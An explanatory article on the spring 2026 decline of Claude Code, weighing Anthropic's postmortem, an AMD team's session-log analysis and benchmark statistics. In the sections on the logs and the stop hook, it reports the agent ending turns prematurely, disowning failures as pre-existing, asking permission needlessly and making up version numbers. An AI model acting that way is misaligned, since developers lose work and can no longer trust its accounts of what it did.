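# The spring 2026 decline of Claude Code and the three changes Anthropic blamed for it

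## How Claude Code works and what happened in spring 2026

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. A developer starts it in a terminal and types a task in ordinary language. The program reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results, sometimes taking dozens of steps. In March and April 2026 many developers complained that it had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions, warnings from cybersecurity professionals about the quality of the code, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

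On April 23 Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that traced the complaints to three changes in its product. The company said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that it had resolved all three problems by April 20, the date of version 2.1.116.

The explanation depends on the difference between a model and the software around it. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and don't change with later requests. On its own it can only produce text, so other software, called a harness, has to send it instructions, run its tools and manage its history. Claude Code is a harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines it as the layer that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, also separates the decision-making loop that the model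 drives from the scaffold that gives it context, tools and a place to run code.

The same model can do good or bad work depending on the harness, because it has only its training and the current request to go on. If the harness leaves out a file or drops the reasoning behind an earlier edit, the model has to fill the gap without that information. Its answers also change if the harness adds an instruction to be brief or passes along a setting that reduces how much work it does. Users may therefore see a real decline when the model hasn't changed, and to them it looks much like a decline in the model itself. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted this account of the spring, writing that the complaints had real causes and that the harness was at fault, not the models.

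### One request, step by step

When a developer types "fix the failing tests", Claude Code sends that sentence along with other material in a single request to the API, the interface through which software reaches Anthropic's models. Hallie (2026), a member of the Claude Code team, lists the other material in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*: the system prompt (standing instructions that Claude Code puts before the user's messages), definitions of the available tools, CLAUDE.md (a file of the project's own rules), the conversation so far, and any files already in use.

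The inference layer sits behind the API and consists of the servers and software that run the model. The servers split the text into tokens, short pieces that each have a number, and the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The servers pick one of the likely tokens, append it to the text and repeat the computation, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes through the model's weights. Hallie notes that most of the waiting time and the cost of output come from this loop, so anyone who wants a faster or cheaper product has a reason to want fewer tokens.

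The model returns thinking blocks, tool calls and text for the user. Thinking blocks contain reasoning that the model writes before it answers or acts, and they are kept separate from its visible reply. Tool calls are requests for the harness to do something, such as read a file or run a command. Anthropic bills the tokens in all three at the same rate.

To fix the failing tests, the model might first write a thinking block and then a tool call to run the test suite. Claude Code runs the suite, adds the error messages to the conversation and sends a new request. The next tool calls search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. By this point, the one sentence the user typed has led to several requests, each longer than the last.

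The requests grow because the model retains nothing between them, so the harness sends the full history every time. That history normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, so its reasons for a given edit remain available to it. Users do not see this reasoning in full. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API returns at most a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the original, and a harness must send the thinking blocks back unchanged when it returns the result of a tool call. Claude Code also saves each message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's computer, which later gave dissatisfied users data they could measure.

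Two settings control how much the model thinks. One is the effort level, which affects how much the model thinks and writes. The levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though not every model offers all five. The effort level is included in the request, and the model has been trained how to behave at each level. Hallie stresses that at higher effort the model not only reasons more but also reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further into a task before it returns to the user. In her illustration of one prompt at two levels, the higher level produces roughly seven times as many tokens. Most users never change the setting, so Anthropic's default largely determines how the model works for them.

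The other setting is adaptive thinking, which arrived with the Opus 4.6 model in February 2026. It lets the model decide at each step how long to think, instead of giving it a fixed budget. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6*, at high effort the model thinks whenever that seems useful, and at lower effort it is more selective. It may write no thinking block on a step that looks simple.

Resending the whole history with every request would be wasteful if the servers had to process all of it again each time. If every exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request carries 100,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together carry 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million, although only 100,000 of those are new. Anthropic's servers therefore keep a prompt cache, which stores the results of processing text already sent, so that sending it again is cheaper and faster.

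The cache matches text exactly, starting from the beginning of the request. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a change at any point forces the servers to recompute everything after it, so Claude Code starts with the parts that rarely change, such as the system prompt. A request whose text is not in the cache is a cache miss, and the servers must process it in full.

Cached text also expires after five minutes or an hour without use, depending on the arrangement. Subscribers who stay within their plan get the hour for their main conversation. Someone who returns to a long session after the cache has expired starts with a large, slow cache miss. This isn't rare. Willison counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spends more time prompting in stale sessions than in fresh ones. The second of the three changes was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume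 a stale session.

Subscribers have a usage limit, which caps how much they can use in a five-hour session or a week. Anthropic explains on its help pages that Claude Code, the Claude website and the desktop app all count toward the same limit, and that conversation length, model choice and effort level affect how quickly subscribers reach it. A fault in the harness can therefore give subscribers worse answers and also fewer answers before they reach the limit. Anthropic wrote in the postmortem that it believed repeated cache misses caused separate complaints about limits draining too fast.

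### February to April 2026

Most of the dates below come from the postmortem and the release notes in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). The date for adaptive thinking comes from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6, with high effort as the default |
| February 9 | | Adaptive thinking becomes the default for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
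| March 4 | 2.1.68 | Anthropic lowers the default effort from high to medium |
| March 26 | | Anthropic ships a caching change that, through a coding error, keeps discarding earlier reasoning |
| April 2 | | The AMD director publishes an analysis of session records |
| April 7 | 2.1.94 | Anthropic reverses the change in default effort |
| April 10 | 2.1.101 | Anthropic fixes the caching error |
| April 16 | 2.1.111 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 and adds a length limit on replies to the system prompt |
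| April 20 | 2.1.116 | Anthropic removes the length instruction |
| April 23 | | Anthropic publishes the postmortem and resets usage limits for all subscribers |

Version 2.1.116 contained only the last of the three fixes. By Anthropic's dates, the other two had been made at least ten days earlier. Only the caching change contained a coding error, so the phrase "three bugs" is imprecise. The lower default effort and the length instruction did what Anthropic had built them to do, and the company had tested both beforehand, but they had effects it had not foreseen or had judged too small to matter.

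The release notes only partly support the date of April 7. Version 2.1.94 raised the default effort for Team and Enterprise customers, people who pay by API key, and those who use Claude through cloud providers. It left out Pro and Max, the paid plans for individuals. Their default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rose with the release of April 22, two days after the date on which Anthropic declared everything resolved. The notes for that release, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, describe the default as "now high (was medium)".

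The notes are probably the better guide, since Anthropic wrote them release by release and broke them down by plan, though the company may have changed the default earlier through its own servers and recorded it late. The gap had narrowed by then anyway. When Opus 4.7 launched on April 16, the default in Claude Code rose to xhigh on all plans for users of the new model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*. That left a gap only for individual subscribers who stayed on older models. The notes for version 2.1.101 list dozens of fixes but don't mention the one for the caching error, so a user who read them on April 10 would not have learned of it.

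The three changes affected three products. Besides Claude Code itself, Anthropic named the Claude Agent SDK, a kit with which developers build agents of their own on the same machinery, and Claude Cowork, a counterpart for office work such as research, documents and spreadsheets. The models involved were these:

| Change | In force, by the postmortem's dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
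| Caching error | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length instruction | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic reported that the API and the inference layer were unaffected. A company that sends requests to Opus 4.6 from its own software writes its own system prompt, keeps its own history and sets its own effort level, so none of the three changes would have reached it. Anthropic's statement does not cover developers who run Claude Code with an API key, because they still use Anthropic's harness. The notes for version 2.1.94 imply that they had also been on medium effort.

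The lower default and the caching error were both in effect for twelve days, from March 26 to April 7. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three problems was present from April 10 to April 16. What a user experienced depended on their plan and model, whether they had changed the default, and whether they tended to leave sessions idle for more than an hour. Anthropic says this variation made the trouble look like "broad, inconsistent degradation". The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

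The switch to adaptive thinking is in the chronology but is not one of the three changes. According to the AMD analysis, the model's thinking had already become much shallower by late February, before the first of the three changes took effect. Responding in April, bcherny named adaptive thinking and the lower default effort as two changes that would have had an impact, and defended both as improvements for most users. In its postmortem about two weeks later, Anthropic conceded that the lower default had been a mistake but did not discuss adaptive thinking.

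## What developers' session records showed

Most of the evidence that users offered that spring was anecdotal. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described people on X, Reddit and the code-hosting site GitHub trading stories, benchmarks and prompts as they tried to work out what had changed. The main exception was a complaint that Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director in the chronology above, filed on April 2 as issue 42796 in Claude Code's GitHub repository. Her group works on compilers, programs that translate code into instructions for a chip. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her saying that she and her colleagues had analyzed months of logs to understand a decline they first noticed in February.

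Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted the full analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), under his own account. It draws on 6,852 session files, the logs that Claude Code keeps on the user's computer. The files contain 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks from January 30 to April 1, across four software projects. Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the logs and wrote the text.

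### Fewer files read before each edit

The main measure is how many files the model read for each edit it made. In early February it mostly worked as a careful programmer does, reading the file, the code that depends on it and the tests before changing anything. By mid-March it read two files per edit, down from 6.6, and a third of its edits were to files it had not recently opened. In some of those edits it inserted new code between a function and the comment explaining it, a mistake that is hard to make after reading the file.

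| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 | Mar 24 – Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of all changes | 4.9% | – | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

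A dash marks a period for which benvanik gave no figure. The self-corrections are phrases such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider" in the model's visible output. A broader ratio, of all research steps to all file changes, fell from 8.7 to 2.8. That is nearly the same proportional drop, so the model had not simply replaced reading with searching.

### Estimating the hidden reasoning

In early March the text of the model's thinking began to disappear from the logs. It was missing from 1.5% of thinking blocks on March 5, from 58% on March 8 and from all of them from March 12. Those blocks still contained the signature, the field that holds the encrypted copy of the reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reported finding the same thing on another machine, with a 600-character signature and no text.

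Encryption hides a text's content but usually not its length. The logs held both the text and the signature for 7,146 blocks, and the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, so benvanik could estimate the length of a missing text from the length of its signature. The conversion in the published tables amounts to dividing the signature's length by about 2.65, so a signature of 1,464 characters corresponds to an estimated 553 characters of thinking.

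On this scale, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters between January 30 and February 8 to about 720 by late February, a drop of 67%. It was 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12, when all the text was gone.

These figures understate how much the model wrote, because the visible text was only a summary. The percentage fall still holds as long as summaries and signatures kept the same proportion to the reasoning. The February fall can be measured directly from the logs, without estimating hidden text, because every block before March 5 still had its text.

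Using the median block is a more serious weakness. The logs contain roughly one thinking block for every 13 tool calls, and steps without a block don't count toward the median, so this measure would miss it if the model began to skip thinking altogether. The median could also fall when total reasoning per task stayed the same, if the model wrote many short blocks between tool calls. According to agent-hypervisor-ai's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's long post on the episode, users who turn off adaptive thinking on Opus 4.6 lose the model's ability to think between calls. A figure for total reasoning per task would have shown whether reasoning fell, but the analysis doesn't include one.

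### The stop hook

A hook is a script that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in its work. Anthropic recommends hooks for actions that must happen every time, because the harness runs them without relying on the model to do so. Vanik's stop hook ran whenever the model tried to end its turn. It searched the model's last message for several dozen phrases, including "should I continue", "good stopping point" and "not caused by my". If it found one, it blocked the stop and prompted the model to continue, at most once per turn.

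benvanik counted 173 matches in the 17 days after March 8, about ten a day, and none before. The zero made the result famous, and it is the less reliable half. Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which the model had tried to stop too soon. A hook can't record anything before someone installs it, and phrases collected from bad sessions will naturally turn up more often in bad sessions. The fair test would have been to search the February transcripts for the same phrases, and the analysis reports no such search. One of its other tables suggests what a search might have found. Before March 8 the user had already needed to correct the model six times for disowning a problem, against 13 times afterwards.

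The count of 173 is also slightly uncertain, because the published breakdown by type of phrase adds up to 149 and the breakdown by day adds up to 176. A match doesn't always indicate a fault either, since the list includes ordinary expressions such as "known issue" and "next session". Agent-hypervisor-ai reported that the hook had no false positives, but Vanik published no check for them. In the Hacker News discussion, one developer noted that Claude had sometimes been right when it said a failure predated its changes.

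The matches were still real, and ten a day is a nuisance for someone who wants agents to work unattended for half an hour. Another commenter in the same discussion had independently built a similar guard against the phrase "pre-existing issue". The hook provides good evidence that the behaviour was common in March, though not of when it started.

### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny answered the analysis on April 6, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, and copied his answer to Hacker News. The analysis had opened with the claim that the decline coincided with the hiding of the thinking text. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display. He said Claude Code had stopped requesting summaries of the reasoning, which saved time, but the model still reasoned as before on Anthropic's servers, and users could restore the summaries with a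 setting. He suggested that Claude, when it found no thinking in the transcripts, might have wrongly concluded that there had been none.

Vanik's figures support Cherny's main point, that hiding the text did not reduce the reasoning. Between March 5 and March 12, the hidden share went from almost nothing to everything, yet the estimates rose from 560 characters to 600. Files read per edit changed little, from 2.5 in the week of March 2 to 2.2 the week after. Cherny's suggestion about the transcripts is less convincing, because the estimates came from signatures and fell most steeply in February, when the text was still there.

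Cherny attributed that drop to two changes, adaptive thinking and the medium default effort. He said both had landed in February, but he dated the second to March 3, which is too late to explain the drop. The postmortem puts it a day later still. He added that Claude Code had announced the lower default in a dialog and let people opt out. One user in the same discussion wrote that they learned about the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day's work.

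Cherny advised users who wanted more thinking to raise the effort level. Laurenzo replied, as vibecodehq quotes her, that in her group's earlier tests no combination of effort settings had changed the model's bias towards the easiest path. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a blog essay, adds that her team had been running at max effort for some time. If so, the lower default would not have affected her team's sessions, because it applied only to users who hadn't chosen a level.

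Vibecodehq also reports that when someone asked Cherny whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, he said there was none. Anthropic had shipped the faulty caching change on March 26, a week before Laurenzo filed her issue.

### One developer's logs

The analysis describes the logs of a single user, apparently Vanik, although Laurenzo wrote of a team. The user did systems programming (low-level code such as drivers for graphics chips) under more than 5,000 words of project rules, and wanted agents to run for half an hour or longer without help. Shallow reasoning does more harm in work like this than in a small fix to a web page. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed a similar limit on its own study of Claude Code transcripts, which covered seven of its technical staff over one month.

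Benvanik's workload also changed, although PC Gamer quotes Laurenzo as telling Anthropic that the group had a "very consistent, high complexity work environment". In February he ran one to three sessions at a time. Encouraged by the results, he scaled up in early March to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. Someone who supervises ten agents at once has less attention for each and may well interrupt them more. By then about a quarter of all requests came from subagents, which handle parts of a task for the main agent, often research. The analysis doesn't specify whether its ratios include the files that the subagents read.

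This scaling up makes every comparison between February and March less reliable, but it can't explain the fall in reading by mid-February, which came first. The evidence for that earlier fall is limited by a small baseline. Claude had deleted Vanik's logs for most of January, so the good period is only two weeks long. Based on the published counts and percentages, it contains about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 14,400 in the next period and 14,900 in the one after.

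The weekly figures are more awkward still:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit |
|---|---|
| January 26 (from January 30) | 21.8 |
| February 2 | 6.3 |
| February 9 | 5.2 |
| February 16 | 2.8 |
| February 23 | 3.2 |
| March 2 | 2.5 |
| March 9 | 2.2 |
| March 16 | 1.7 |
| March 23 | 2.0 |
| March 30 | 1.6 |

The biggest drop in the ratio, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before adaptive thinking became the default. The first row covers just three days, when Vanik was most likely doing work that needed a lot of reading and few edits. If the stage of a project can change the ratio that much in a week, it could also account for some of the later fall. The baseline also mixes two models, because Opus 4.6 came out on February 5 and the earlier sessions must have used a predecessor.

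The most widely repeated numbers are the least reliable. According to the analysis, Vanik typed about as many prompts in March as in February (5,701 against 5,608), while requests to Anthropic's servers rose from 1,498 to 119,341 and their cost at list prices rose from $345 to $42,121. But every prompt needs at least one request, and usually several, so 5,608 prompts can't have produced only 1,498 requests. Most of February's requests must be missing from the count, as most of January's admittedly are, so the 80-fold increase isn't reliable. Agent-hypervisor-ai repeated the cost figures as a measure of the damage.

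The analysis's evidence that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy has a similar flaw. benvanik found that the hour of the day with the most thinking had 2.6 times as much as the hour with the least before March 8, and 8.8 times as much afterwards. The 8.8 depends on a single hour of the night with 13 thinking blocks. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again.

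According to agent-hypervisor-ai, several commenters doubted the analysis because Claude, the model under suspicion, had written it. Others answered that counting file reads is mechanical and doesn't depend on the model's opinion. That is fair for the counts, which anyone with the logs could repeat, but Claude also wrote the explanations, which go well beyond what the data support. A section on the user's vocabulary reports a 642% rise in the word "simplest", which works out at about four uses before March 8 and 19 after. The report ends with a plea, in Claude's name, to have its ability to think restored.

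Even allowing for these problems, the records show a decline. Several measures moved in the same direction over two months, and the rise in edits to unread files is too large to dismiss even if the data are quite noisy. The size of the decline is much less certain than figures such as 70% or 67% suggest.

### The fall in February came too early

Vanik's logs end on April 1. According to Anthropic's dates, the length instruction came too late to affect them, and the caching error could have affected only the last week. The lower default effort was therefore the only one of the three changes in force for most of March.

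Most of the decline in these logs happened before March 4, so a change made that day can't have caused it. Leaving out the odd first row, files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, about three quarters of the total fall to 1.6 at the end of March. More than nine tenths of the drop in estimated thinking also came before March. The postmortem may be correct about its three changes and still leave out the cause of the decline that Laurenzo reported.

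Other measures got worse later. Interruptions tripled after March 8 and almost doubled again after March 24, and the model's visible self-corrections kept rising. This roughly fits the explanation that lower effort and then lost reasoning made an existing problem worse, but a developer with too many agents to watch would produce much the same pattern.

Adaptive thinking is the obvious possible cause of the change in February. The period of deep thinking in the logs ends on February 8, the day before adaptive thinking became the default, and Cherny agreed that it would have affected the depth of thinking. But Opus 4.6, which came out four days before the default changed, may also have contributed, and Vanik's logs can't separate the two effects.

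### Steps with no reasoning

Anthropic provided better evidence against adaptive thinking. Within a day of his first reply, Cherny looked at five transcripts from a user who had complained on Hacker News. He reported that every request had been sent at high effort, which he had confirmed in Anthropic's usage records, so the default effort was not to blame. The model had written no reasoning on the steps where it made up a version number for the payment service Stripe, the end of an identifier for a code change, and a list of software packages. Its answers were correct on the steps where it had reasoned at length.

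Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking seemed to allot too little reasoning to some steps, and said he was investigating with the team responsible for the model. The explanation is plausible, because a question about a version number looks too easy to need reasoning, but a model that answers immediately may fail to detect that it lacks the answer and needs to look it up.

This evidence is stronger than Vanik's in one respect, because it compares steps within the same sessions, with the same user and effort level. But the sample is very small, with all five transcripts coming from one dissatisfied user. Cherny also did not say how often the model answered correctly without reasoning. If most steps without reasoning went well, as they may have on simple work, a lack of reasoning would be a risk factor but not a full explanation.

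Cherny suggested temporarily turning off adaptive thinking. One commenter in the same discussion said that this made a huge difference. Another, JamesSwift, tried it but soon reported more bad sessions and decided that it didn't solve the problem. agent-hypervisor-ai mentions a user who saw no fabrications in 20 hours of work with the mode off, but used 30 to 40% more tokens. None of these people ran the same tasks with the mode on and off.

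The postmortem doesn't mention the finding. Agent-hypervisor-ai's April 24 update considers three possible reasons for the omission: the caching error caused the steps without reasoning, the medium default effort caused them, or the idea failed on closer inspection. Cherny's findings about those requests rule out medium effort. The caching error is an unlikely explanation because it deleted reasoning the model had already written, whereas Cherny described steps on which the model wrote none. The error could conceivably have had an indirect effect, if a model reasons less when its history contains no earlier reasoning. Otherwise, either the idea did fail, or Anthropic regarded the problem as a trait of the model and so left it out of an account of product changes.

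The postmortem also doesn't address the complaint that Claude Code was passing work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model. Selecting Opus sets the model for the main conversation, but a harness that uses subagents can in principle run them on a different model. Vanik's logs from March include 31,292 requests by subagents, but the published tables don't break them down by model, so they don't show whether the complaint was right. Delegation wouldn't necessarily be a fault, since a small model may be good enough to search for a file. It would matter if Claude Code had begun to delegate more work in the spring, or harder work.

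### Cause and coincidence in session logs

*The Claude Code Nerf* calls these logs the only hard evidence that a user can produce when a tool gets quietly worse. That is about right for the agent's behaviour. A log records which files the model opened and in what order, so it is far more reliable than memory, and Laurenzo's complaint got a detailed answer when vaguer ones had not. The dates in the logs also rule out the three changes as a cause of the fall in February.

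It is harder to tell which of the remaining causes is the right one. Between February 5 and March 12, Vanik's tools changed at least four times, with a new model, adaptive thinking, a lower default effort and hidden thinking text. His own way of working changed in that period too. Many combinations of these changes could explain a single series of numbers that drifts downward over the same five weeks.

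The logs lack a comparison group. Users who had chosen high effort before March 4 could have served as one, because they kept that setting when Anthropic lowered the default. If they saw the same decline as other users, it could not have come from the default. Anthropic could have made that comparison, since it could look up the effort level of any request. Developers could have tested adaptive thinking on their own by giving Claude Code the same tasks with the mode on and off, in random order, and counting the errors.

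Laurenzo's trials of different effort settings came closest to this, but she gave no numbers in the reply where she mentioned them. According to PC Gamer, she also said she could reproduce the bad results with the same prompt, so they were probably not just bad luck. To show a decline, she would also have had to run that prompt on the January model and harness.

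## What outside benchmarks could detect

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so anyone can run it again later and compare the scores. On April 12 BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark called BridgeBench, said on X that such a comparison "just proved" that Opus 4.6 had become worse. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy on a hallucination test, which counts false claims about a piece of code, fell from 83.3% to 68.3%, and that its rank fell from second the week before to tenth. BridgeMind's post put the rise in hallucinations at 98%, but those two accuracies imply 90%.

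The software researcher Paul Calcraft soon pointed out that BridgeMind had compared scores from two different tests, the earlier with 6 tasks and the later with 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the model's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and Calcraft traced most of that drop to a single fabrication. According to VentureBeat (2026), a community note on BridgeMind's post made the same objection.

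One fabrication can matter this much because six tasks contain few questions. Evan-dong's *Opus 4.6 Hallucination Rate Hit 33%* gives the full test as 30 tasks and 175 questions, or about six questions per task. Six tasks would then have about 35 questions, each worth about 2.9 points, which is more than the whole 2.2-point drop. If BridgeBench marked each task simply right or wrong, one more failure would have lowered the score from 83.3% (five out of six) to 66.7% (four out of six), a steeper fall than the one BridgeMind announced.

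Calcraft's scores must use a slightly different measure from BridgeMind's, since he reports 87.6% for the six tasks listed at 83.3% in the original post. If the two measures are close, the model averaged about 64% on the 24 new tasks. Those tasks may just have been harder, and there is no earlier score on them for comparison.

The rebuttal refutes BridgeMind's proof, but it doesn't show that the model was unchanged. With only 35 questions in each run, chance could move the difference by about 16 points either way, so a real fall of ten points might have gone unnoticed. A commenter under bratao's *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops* (2026) noted that the website didn't give the number of runs, and assumed there had been only one.

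The dates don't fit the postmortem either. If the earlier run was from the previous week, as the post implies, none of Anthropic's three changes began between the two runs. The company had already fixed the caching error by April 12.

### MarginLab's daily test

MarginLab, which says it has no ties to the model developers, had been running a more careful test since January. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it runs Claude Code every day on a selected set of 50 tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and records how many pass. It also logs tokens, cost, running time and tool calls, which could reveal an agent that still solves its tasks but uses more time or tokens to do so.

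*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) uses fairly demanding tasks. It excludes edits of ten lines or fewer, and its reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. MarginLab runs the tasks in Claude Code itself, so a fault in that harness can lower the score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* instead uses one setup for every model, which makes the models easier to compare but would miss a fault in Claude Code. The center also found that changing the harness alone shifted the scores of OpenAI's GPT models.

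In late January, when Claude Code was using the earlier model Opus 4.5, MarginLab reported a statistically significant drop of about four points from a baseline of 58%. Hacker News commenters raised several objections to that result in a discussion copied on frontpage. The most serious is that MarginLab seemed to treat the baseline as exact, even though it also came from a limited number of runs. A valid test has to allow for uncertainty in both the baseline and the later score.

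The chart started on January 8, so by January 29 it covered at most 22 daily runs, or 1,100 attempts. A four-point drop over that many attempts is clearly statistically significant if the baseline is known exactly. But if the baseline also came from 1,100 attempts, a drop would have to exceed about 4.1 points to be significant, and MarginLab's would fall just short.

MarginLab also checked for daily, weekly and monthly changes, which gave it many chances of a false alarm. A daily test with a 5% error rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent. That is a good reason to ignore a single bad day, but it doesn't explain the monthly figure.

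Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team replied in the discussion that the company had introduced a harness fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. That explains little of the alert, because the fault could have affected at most three daily runs. To lower a 22-day average by four points, it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by about 29 points, to half its normal level, but the low reading one commenter quoted was 50%, well above that.

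Another user asked whether Anthropic had its own tests for such faults. Shihipar said that it did and that the team had added tests to catch this particular fault, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for so many kinds of work.

### How many runs it takes

The margin of error on a pass rate p from n independent tasks is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 tasks at 56%, that is 13.8 percentage points either way. An unchanged agent could score 44% one day and 68% another, and neither result would be very surprising.

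Measuring over a longer period reduces the margin of error, but slowly, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. The last two columns below are calculated for a pass rate of 56%.

| Runs | Time at 50 a day | MarginLab's threshold | Margin on one pass rate | Margin on the difference between two equal periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | ±13.8 | ±13.8 | ±19.5 |
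| 350 | 1 week | ±4.8 | ±5.2 | ±7.4 |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | ±2.3 | ±2.6 | ±3.7 |
| 4,300 | 12 weeks | – | ±1.5 | ±2.1 |

MarginLab's thresholds roughly match the margin of error for a single pass rate, so they still appear to leave out the baseline's uncertainty, which the last column includes.

A fall of three points would matter to users. On CAIS's uniform setup, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, so three points is more than half the gain from one model to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs this many tasks in each period:

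n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the pass rate before the change and p₂ is the rate after it. The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With rates of 56% and 53%, the formula gives about 4,300 tasks for each period. MarginLab would need 86 days of results before the change and 86 days after it, but the lower default effort was in force for only about five weeks. SWE-Bench Pro's public set contains only 731 tasks.

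The calculation assumes a new task for each run, but MarginLab repeats a fixed set, which makes a change on those tasks easier to detect. Suppose that Claude Code always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 14, and solves the other 16 half the time. Its average is still 56%, but only the 16 uncertain tasks make the score vary from day to day, so the daily margin falls from 13.8 points to 7.8. Detecting a three-point fall would then take about 1,400 runs, or four weeks of testing, in each period. The result would apply only to those 50 tasks, however, and more repetitions would not reveal a decline in kinds of work that the set leaves out.

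Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, recommended running a set of 300 tasks five to ten times a day. That is 1,500 to 3,000 attempts a day, enough to reach 4,300 in two or three days. MarginLab's 50 daily attempts would have cost about $100 to $150 at API prices in January, so Press's schedule would cost about $3,000 to $9,000 a day. Press also warned that overloaded servers could affect the scores. Other commenters objected that a tracker should include this effect, because users work with the same servers.

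For a known change, a paired test is much cheaper. A tester can run every task twice on the same day, once at medium effort and once at high, so that busy servers affect both runs about equally. The tester then looks only at the tasks where the results differ. In the example above, about 1,400 pairs, costing roughly $5,600 to $8,400, would be enough to detect a three-point difference. A large company that depended on Claude Code could have afforded this test in March, and could have run it because users could still choose high effort.

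### What the tracker could have seen in spring

On April 6, StanAngeloff reported in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that MarginLab's status for Claude Code on Opus 4.6 was "Nominal". The lower default effort and the caching error were both in effect by then, but the tracker had not flagged a problem.

For the lower default, this is weak evidence that the damage was limited on tasks of this kind. The whole month before April 6 came after the change. If MarginLab used the default setting and took its baseline from February, a drop of eight or ten points should have triggered an alert. A three-point drop could easily have gone undetected. With 1,400 independent runs in each period, a proper test would detect a drop that small only about one time in three.

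In January MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription for its tracker. If it kept that subscription, it was on the kind of plan that the complaints were about. One commenter suspected that the tracker paid by the token, which would have left Anthropic no financial reason to give it worse service. The same commenter suggested, without evidence, that Anthropic might recognise benchmark requests and treat them better.

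Extra benchmark runs would not have revealed the caching error, because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Automated benchmarks start each task in a fresh session and work straight through it, which is probably the most important limit on outside tests of an agent.

The length instruction was almost as hard to detect. It was in place from April 16 to April 20, long enough for about 250 MarginLab runs. That many runs gives a margin of error of six points, larger than the 3% loss Anthropic later measured. The instruction also took effect the same day Opus 4.7 launched with a higher default effort, so there was no earlier score to compare with.

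Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports a daily SWE-Bench Pro pass rate of about 54% under Opus 4.6 and 65% under Opus 4.7. Brown credits the new model with the whole gain, but some of it may have come from the higher default effort. He also reports a later fall to 52%, which passed his threshold for significance. If his daily sample was as small as MarginLab's, a 13-point fall on one day is at the edge of what chance could explain, and he advises against trusting a single day. He sells a service for switching between models, so he has a commercial interest in showing that their performance drifts.

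### Code that passes its tests

Even an accurate pass rate measures only some of the problems developers reported. These benchmarks check whether the finished code passes a set of tests. Laurenzo's group complained that the agent edited files it hadn't read and kept stopping to ask for permission, but an agent can do both and still pass the tests.

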